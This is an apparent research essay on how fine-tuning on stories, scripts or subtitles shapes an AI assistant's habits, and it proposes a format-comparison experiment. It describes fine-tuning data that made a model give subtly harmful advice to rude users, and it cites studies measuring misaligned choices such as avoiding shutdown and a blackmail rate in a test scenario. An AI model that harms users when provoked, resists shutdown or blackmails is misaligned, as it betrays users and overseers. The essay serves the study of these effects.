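The researchers made each story in two steps. A language model wrote a conversation between two people, with a name before each turn, and then a model added third-person narration around it. The finished stories are 500 to 1,000 words long and have no clear plot. The first step produced scripts, so the researchers could have compared training on scripts with training on narrated stories, but they report training only on the narrated versions.

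In most of the experiments, each story became a chat in which the user asks for a story and the Assistant supplies it. GPT-4.1 or Kimi K2.6 was fine-tuned on these chats, and the Assistant was then tested in conversations unrelated to stories.

In one set of stories, a helper gives good advice until the other character insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The narration is neutral, so only the helper's dialogue shows this behavior. After training on 6,000 stories that included 100 of these, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who turned rude, and in none with a polite user. After training on harmless stories only, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

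Some of that 16% may come from the model giving in to an annoyed user, so the researchers ran a stricter test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice and the user offered one safe and one unsafe option. The model trained on 100 harmful stories recommended the unsafe option in close to 0% of answers, while a model trained on 2,000 did so in 8.4% to 64.4%, depending on the scenario. This suggests that a habit of speech can pass from stories to chat, though 100 examples may not be enough. A bare script of the same conversations would contain the same insults and bad advice, and might have worked just as well.

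### Attitudes that appear only in the narration

Another experiment conveyed the trait only through narration, which a script containing only dialogue would omit. In each story, one person helps another either with a spreadsheet or with a painful event such as losing a job. The helper is competent and never says whether they like or dislike the work. The narration shows their attitude through body language, such as fingers that settle easily on the keyboard or stop halfway through a word. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers discarded any in which the narration stated a preference outright.

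Kimi K2.6 was trained on 4,000 stories of each type, four times over, and asked to choose between pairs of tasks. The table gives the average probability of each choice.

| Training stories | Spreadsheet task over emotional support | Logic task over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets, dislikes emotional support | 66% | 61% |
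| Helper dislikes spreadsheets, likes emotional support | 16% | 32% |

The tasks in the last column, such as solving a hard Sudoku or finding a romance novel to suit a mood, never appeared in training, so the model had evidently learned something broader than an opinion of spreadsheets. Stories about Latin and botany had a similar effect. The model chose Latin 81% of the time after stories whose helpers liked it and 22% after stories whose helpers didn't. GPT-4.1 chose spreadsheets 24% of the time before any training, 67% after the favourable stories and 19% after the unfavourable ones. The drop to 19% is weaker evidence, because neutral stories also made GPT-4.1 much less likely to choose spreadsheets.

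All the stories about a subject drew on one pool of dialogues, so the narration must account for the difference. For example, Daniel might say "Probably. When did it stop?" in two stories, pulling the radio towards him in one and leaving it where Ruth put it down in the other. The subtitles would be identical, and so would the text that Csaky and Recski extracted from novels. A screenplay could distinguish the stories only with a direction such as "(pulling the radio closer)".

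Prose alone can therefore shift the Assistant, and narration can pass on traits that are missing from the dialogue. The experiment doesn't show that prose has more effect than scripts, because it didn't test any scripts. The stories also repeat one attitude thousands of times, unlike any library of novels.

### Whose habits the Assistant picks up

The researchers next tested whether the Assistant picks up more from helpful characters or dismissive ones. They gave each kind a tracer, an arbitrary and easily recognised behaviour that shows whether the Assistant has picked anything up from that character. When told not to do something, helpful characters start dropping facts about bees into the conversation, while dismissive characters talk about crows. A second set of stories swaps the animals, in case one is easier to learn.

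Each set had 8,000 stories, half for each of the two kinds of character. Half of the stories contained no prohibition and no animals. After training Kimi K2.6 on a set, the researchers had another model play a user who chatted for two turns and then forbade something, such as marble in a bathroom. A judge model checked the replies for bees and crows.

| Rival to the helpful character | Helpful character's tracer | Rival's tracer |
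|---|---|---|
| Dismissive and unhelpful | About 50% | About 10% |
| Polite, but asking for help | About 30% | About 20% |

Three other rivals (a sarcastic helper, a saboteur and a peer) also had less influence than the helpful character, and the sizes of their gaps fell between these two. The tracers still appeared, though less often, when the prohibition came in the user's opening message, which never happens in the stories.

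The second row bears on claim (b), about the roles of helper and helped. Both characters are polite, but the Assistant is more like the helper, whose job resembles its own. It also picks up a good deal from the person asking for help. A model has to distinguish the speakers to favour the helper, so the 10-point gap might well shrink if the same dialogues were unlabelled subtitles.

### More narration around the same dialogue

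An appendix to *Story Imprinting* comes a little closer to a comparison of formats. It extends an experiment in which the helper's clothes or coffee cup show the name of an elite university, such as Yale, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. The researchers filled in the name only after a model had written the story, so nothing else about the helpers differed systematically. GPT-4.1 picked up the elite helpers' tracer in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' in 21.7%.

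They then narrated the same dialogues in two ways. The light versions average 556 to 584 words, with about three mentions of the university. The rich versions average around 1,000 words, with about five mentions. For the rich versions, they prompted for a richly narrated story rather than a screenplay with stage directions.

| Tracers | Elite advantage, light narration | Elite advantage, rich narration |
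|---|---|---|
| Otters and octopuses | 22 points | 28 points |
| Dolphins and elephants | 25 points | 3 points |
| Bees and crows | 14 points | 6 points |

Extra narration increased the advantage once and reduced it twice. This does not establish that sparer, more script-like text is better, because the light versions are still prose and the table measures how far the model favoured one kind of helper, not how much it learned from the stories overall. The advantage would also shrink if both tracers became more common.

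The more useful lesson is that the choice of animals to test can determine the conclusion. A researcher who tested only otters and octopuses would conclude that rich narration helps, but would conclude the opposite from dolphins and elephants alone.

### Stories outside the chat format

In the experiments so far, the Assistant wrote the stories in its own turn, so it may have picked up the characters' habits only because it had written their lines. To check this, the researchers trained the base model DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the stories as plain documents, with no chat template. They then used Askell and colleagues' 2021 prompt to elicit a helpful assistant from it.

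The resulting persona favoured the helpful character's tracer over the rival's in all five pairings. When a different prompt introduced Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television, the model favoured the tracers of dismissive and sarcastic characters. So the stories don't have to appear in the Assistant's turn to have an effect.

Transfer seems to depend on the stories making up a large share of the training text. The researchers report substantially weaker transfer in the base model when they mixed the stories into text resembling a pretraining corpus, though they give no figures. In other experiments, simple triggered habits survived mixing with ordinary example chats. Real scripts and novels are always diluted in pretraining, so the weaker result is more relevant, and the large effects in the tables are a poor guide to what happens there.

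The researchers also tried stories about AI characters. In these preliminary experiments, AI characters' habits did not transfer to the Assistant significantly more than human characters' habits did. If this result holds up, an obliging pharmacist in a television drama could influence an assistant about as much as a film robot with the same manner, and so could the many similar human characters in novels.

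### A difficulty for the persona selection model

In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic treat post-training as evidence about which character the Assistant is. A story about Ruth and Daniel is poor evidence because a patient Assistant and a brusque one would presumably write much the same story if asked. The example should therefore hardly change the weight of either hypothesis. It is also hard to believe that pretraining supplied a persona who talks about crows when told not to do something.

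*Story Imprinting* proposes instead that the model matches patterns in its internal state. Let S be that state just after a prohibition, and B the behaviour that follows:

S(story) → B in training, so S(chat) → B in use, if S(chat) is similar enough to S(story)

The state in the story is more like the state in a chat with the Assistant if the character has been helpful earlier, and less like it if the character has been dismissive. This explanation fits the results, but it doesn't yet predict much because the researchers don't commit to a measure of similarity.

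A defender of the persona selection model could reasonably reply that the stories may change what the language model predicts about helpful people in general, and therefore change the Assistant, which is modelled on such people. The experiment with the base model fits this explanation quite well. The explanation would still add to the theory, since the stories would be altering the available characters rather than selecting among them.

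Neither account predicts which format should work best. A labelled script resembles a chat, which might make the internal states more similar, but transfer between stories and chats was strong despite their differences.

### Documents, chats and lessons

Fine-tuning a finished model is a lower-compute substitute for changing its pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then described situations to each model and had it choose between an action its developers would approve of and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

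| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text, a smaller share than film subtitles have in the Pile, so a small source can evidently have a large effect. But these documents were closely targeted at the test, with about 2,800 for each test question on the topics they covered. Nothing in a subtitle collection is targeted that closely at how an assistant behaves.

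The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. Tice and colleagues mixed these together, so their main results can't show whether the fiction had more effect than the news articles. The only script-like documents were the lecture transcripts, which have one speaker.

The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, although it had been more misaligned before post-training. A test of scripts would therefore have to measure the model both before and after post-training.

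In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably and the narration describes its inner state and reasons. A large mixture of the two lowered a model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They did not report training on the same stories without that narration, and they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have done as well.

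They also rewrote documents about the constitution as chats in which a user asks questions and the Assistant answers. This changed the format while keeping the content roughly constant, which is rare in this research. Models trained on the documents remembered the content better and made up less than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller for open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour than on knowledge. Elsewhere in the same work, three million tokens of chats in which the Assistant advised a user on an ethical dilemma improved behaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of training situations built to resemble the test. So the better format seems to depend on whether the aim is to teach facts about a character or the character's conduct, and claim (c), about character and voice, concerns conduct.

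Teaching sessions are closer to scripts. In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) used dialogues in which a student and a human tutor take turns, without narration. They trained a model to write a suitable tutor reply, then learned a separate vector for each tutor that moved the reply from an average tutor's style towards that tutor's own. So turns alone can convey a tutor's individual teaching style. But they trained the model to produce the tutor's turns, much as post-training does with the Assistant's, so their result doesn't show what a model would pick up from lessons it only read.

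### One dialogue in three formats

The missing test would put the same conversation into all three formats. Suppose that Daniel's tracer is to mention lighthouses after being told not to do something. As a labelled script:

```
RUTH: Don't touch the speaker.
DANIEL: All right. Lighthouses once burned
whale oil, you know. I'll start with the fuse.
```

As unlabelled subtitles:

```
Don't touch the speaker.
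All right.
Lighthouses once burned whale oil, you know.
I'll start with the fuse.
```

And as narrated prose:

> "Don't touch the speaker," Ruth said.
>
> Daniel put down the screwdriver. "All right. Lighthouses once burned whale oil, you know. I'll start with the fuse."

The helpers should be equally helpful in every format, because the kind of character alone made a 40-point difference in *Story Imprinting*. The narration should be neutral in the main comparison. A fourth version could add an attitude to the narration, and a fifth could put the same attitude into a script's stage directions, to test how much of it a screenplay can convey.

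Each format needs its own tracer if one model is to read all three. Rotating the tracers over three training sets separates the effect of the format from the appeal of the subject:

| Training set | Script | Subtitles | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lighthouses | Glaciers | Origami |
| 2 | Glaciers | Origami | Lighthouses |
| 3 | Origami | Lighthouses | Glaciers |

Every tracer, with its own pool of dialogues, now appears once in every format. Training some models on a single format would also be worthwhile, because a model trained on all three might learn to associate origami with prose.

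Prose takes more words to convey the same conversation, so the researcher has to decide what to hold equal. The lengths in this table are invented but plausible.

| Format | Words per conversation | Words in 2,000 conversations | Conversations in 800,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | 400 | 800,000 | 2,000 |
| Script | 430 | 860,000 | 1,860 |
| Prose | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 800 |

The prose version of a conversation is two and a half times as long as the subtitle version, so training sets matched on number of conversations differ in amount of text, and vice versa. Matching the number of conversations shows what narration adds to a given piece of talk. Matching the amount of text shows which format has more effect per word, which is what matters in a corpus of limited size. Prose could do better in the first comparison and worse in the second, so both are worth running. A researcher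 could also match both quantities by padding the shorter sets with unrelated text, such as gardening advice.

The experiment should also control the share of conversations in the training text. They could make up all of it in one version, 10% in another and 1% in a third, with ordinary web pages as the rest. The effects of different formats may weaken at different rates as their share falls. Every model should then go through identical post-training and be tested before and after it.

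Replies that don't look like chat could also distort a comparison of formats. Some of the models in *Story Imprinting* occasionally answered a user with a passage of narrative or a stage direction, and the researchers excluded these replies when they calculated the rates for rival characters. That is sensible when every model was trained on prose. But a model trained on scripts might write both speakers' lines more often than a model trained on prose lapses into narration, so the two models would have different shares of their replies excluded. A researcher comparing formats should therefore report results with and without these replies, and report how often they occur as a separate finding.

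To test claim (b), the researcher could give the helper and the person seeking help different tracers, and see whether the Assistant still favours the helper's when the speakers have no names. To test claim (a), about turn-taking, the researcher would need to use a base model and count how often it stops at the end of its own turn. Lighthouses are only a stand-in for manners, so a later version could replace them with an ordinary habit, such as asking a question before giving advice, though the model will already have seen many examples of that habit elsewhere.

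### How many training runs it would take

Suppose that the script's tracer appears in 30% of 1,000 test conversations and the prose's in 20% of another 1,000. If the conversations are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The gap of 10 percentage points is then a little over five standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. These are roughly the rates for the helper and the person seeking help in *Story Imprinting*. *Story Imprinting* measured both rates in the same conversations, which changes the calculation slightly. If no conversation contained both tracers, the gap would be about four and a half standard errors.

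But those conversations, at most 1,000 of them, came from only four training runs. Two runs on the same stories can turn out differently because the computer starts from different random numbers or reads the stories in another order. If τ is the standard deviation between runs, R the number of runs per format and m the number of conversations per run, the standard error for separately trained models becomes

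√(2τ² / R + (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (R × m))

| Spread between runs (τ) | Runs per format | Conversations per run | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 250 | 1.9 points | 5.2 |
| 5 points | 4 | 250 | 4.0 points | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 4 | 250 | 7.3 points | 1.4 |
| 10 points | 4 | 2,500 | 7.1 points | 1.4 |
| 10 points | 20 | 50 | 3.7 points | 2.7 |

The spreads are guesses. With a spread of 10 points, using ten times as many conversations barely strengthens the evidence, whereas dividing the original 1,000 among twenty runs nearly doubles its strength. A model trained on all three formats may give better evidence, because a run that picks up tracers readily could do so in every format, and subtracting one format's rate from another's would cancel that shared effect. If the tracers compete with each other, though, the subtraction increases the noise.

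Training settings can matter as much as chance. When the researchers repeated the university experiment on Kimi K2.6, the elite helpers' tracer led by 44.7% to 13.0%. With a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and larger batches of stories, the lead fell to 26.5% against 23.3%. A comparison of formats at a single setting could therefore miss a real difference. The true difference may also be small, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from dialogue and from narration mostly worked in both formats. A team that can do only four runs per format should probably not expect a clear answer.

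### Taking scripts out of pretraining

Even a clean result would show only how each format can affect a model already trained on plenty of both. Whether scripts did shape an assistant is a question about pretraining, and Tice and colleagues have shown how one might approach it. They used lists of terms to find text about AI, removed the 9.3% of pretraining documents that matched, and replaced them with extra copies of the rest. A researcher could do the same with scripts, subtitles and transcripts, then train a second model with an equal amount of fiction removed instead.

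Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. A test would need three models, one trained on all the data, one with scripts removed, and one with the same amount of fiction removed instead. Training each model four times would take about 240,000 GPU-hours. Adding text late in training takes much less compute, and Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from documents added only in the last tenth. But late additions can't show what happens when the text is missing from the start.

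Removing the scripts also depends on finding them, and a classifier would miss some on ordinary web pages. If the model trained on the filtered data still talked just like the others, the missed scripts might have been enough to teach it to talk that way.
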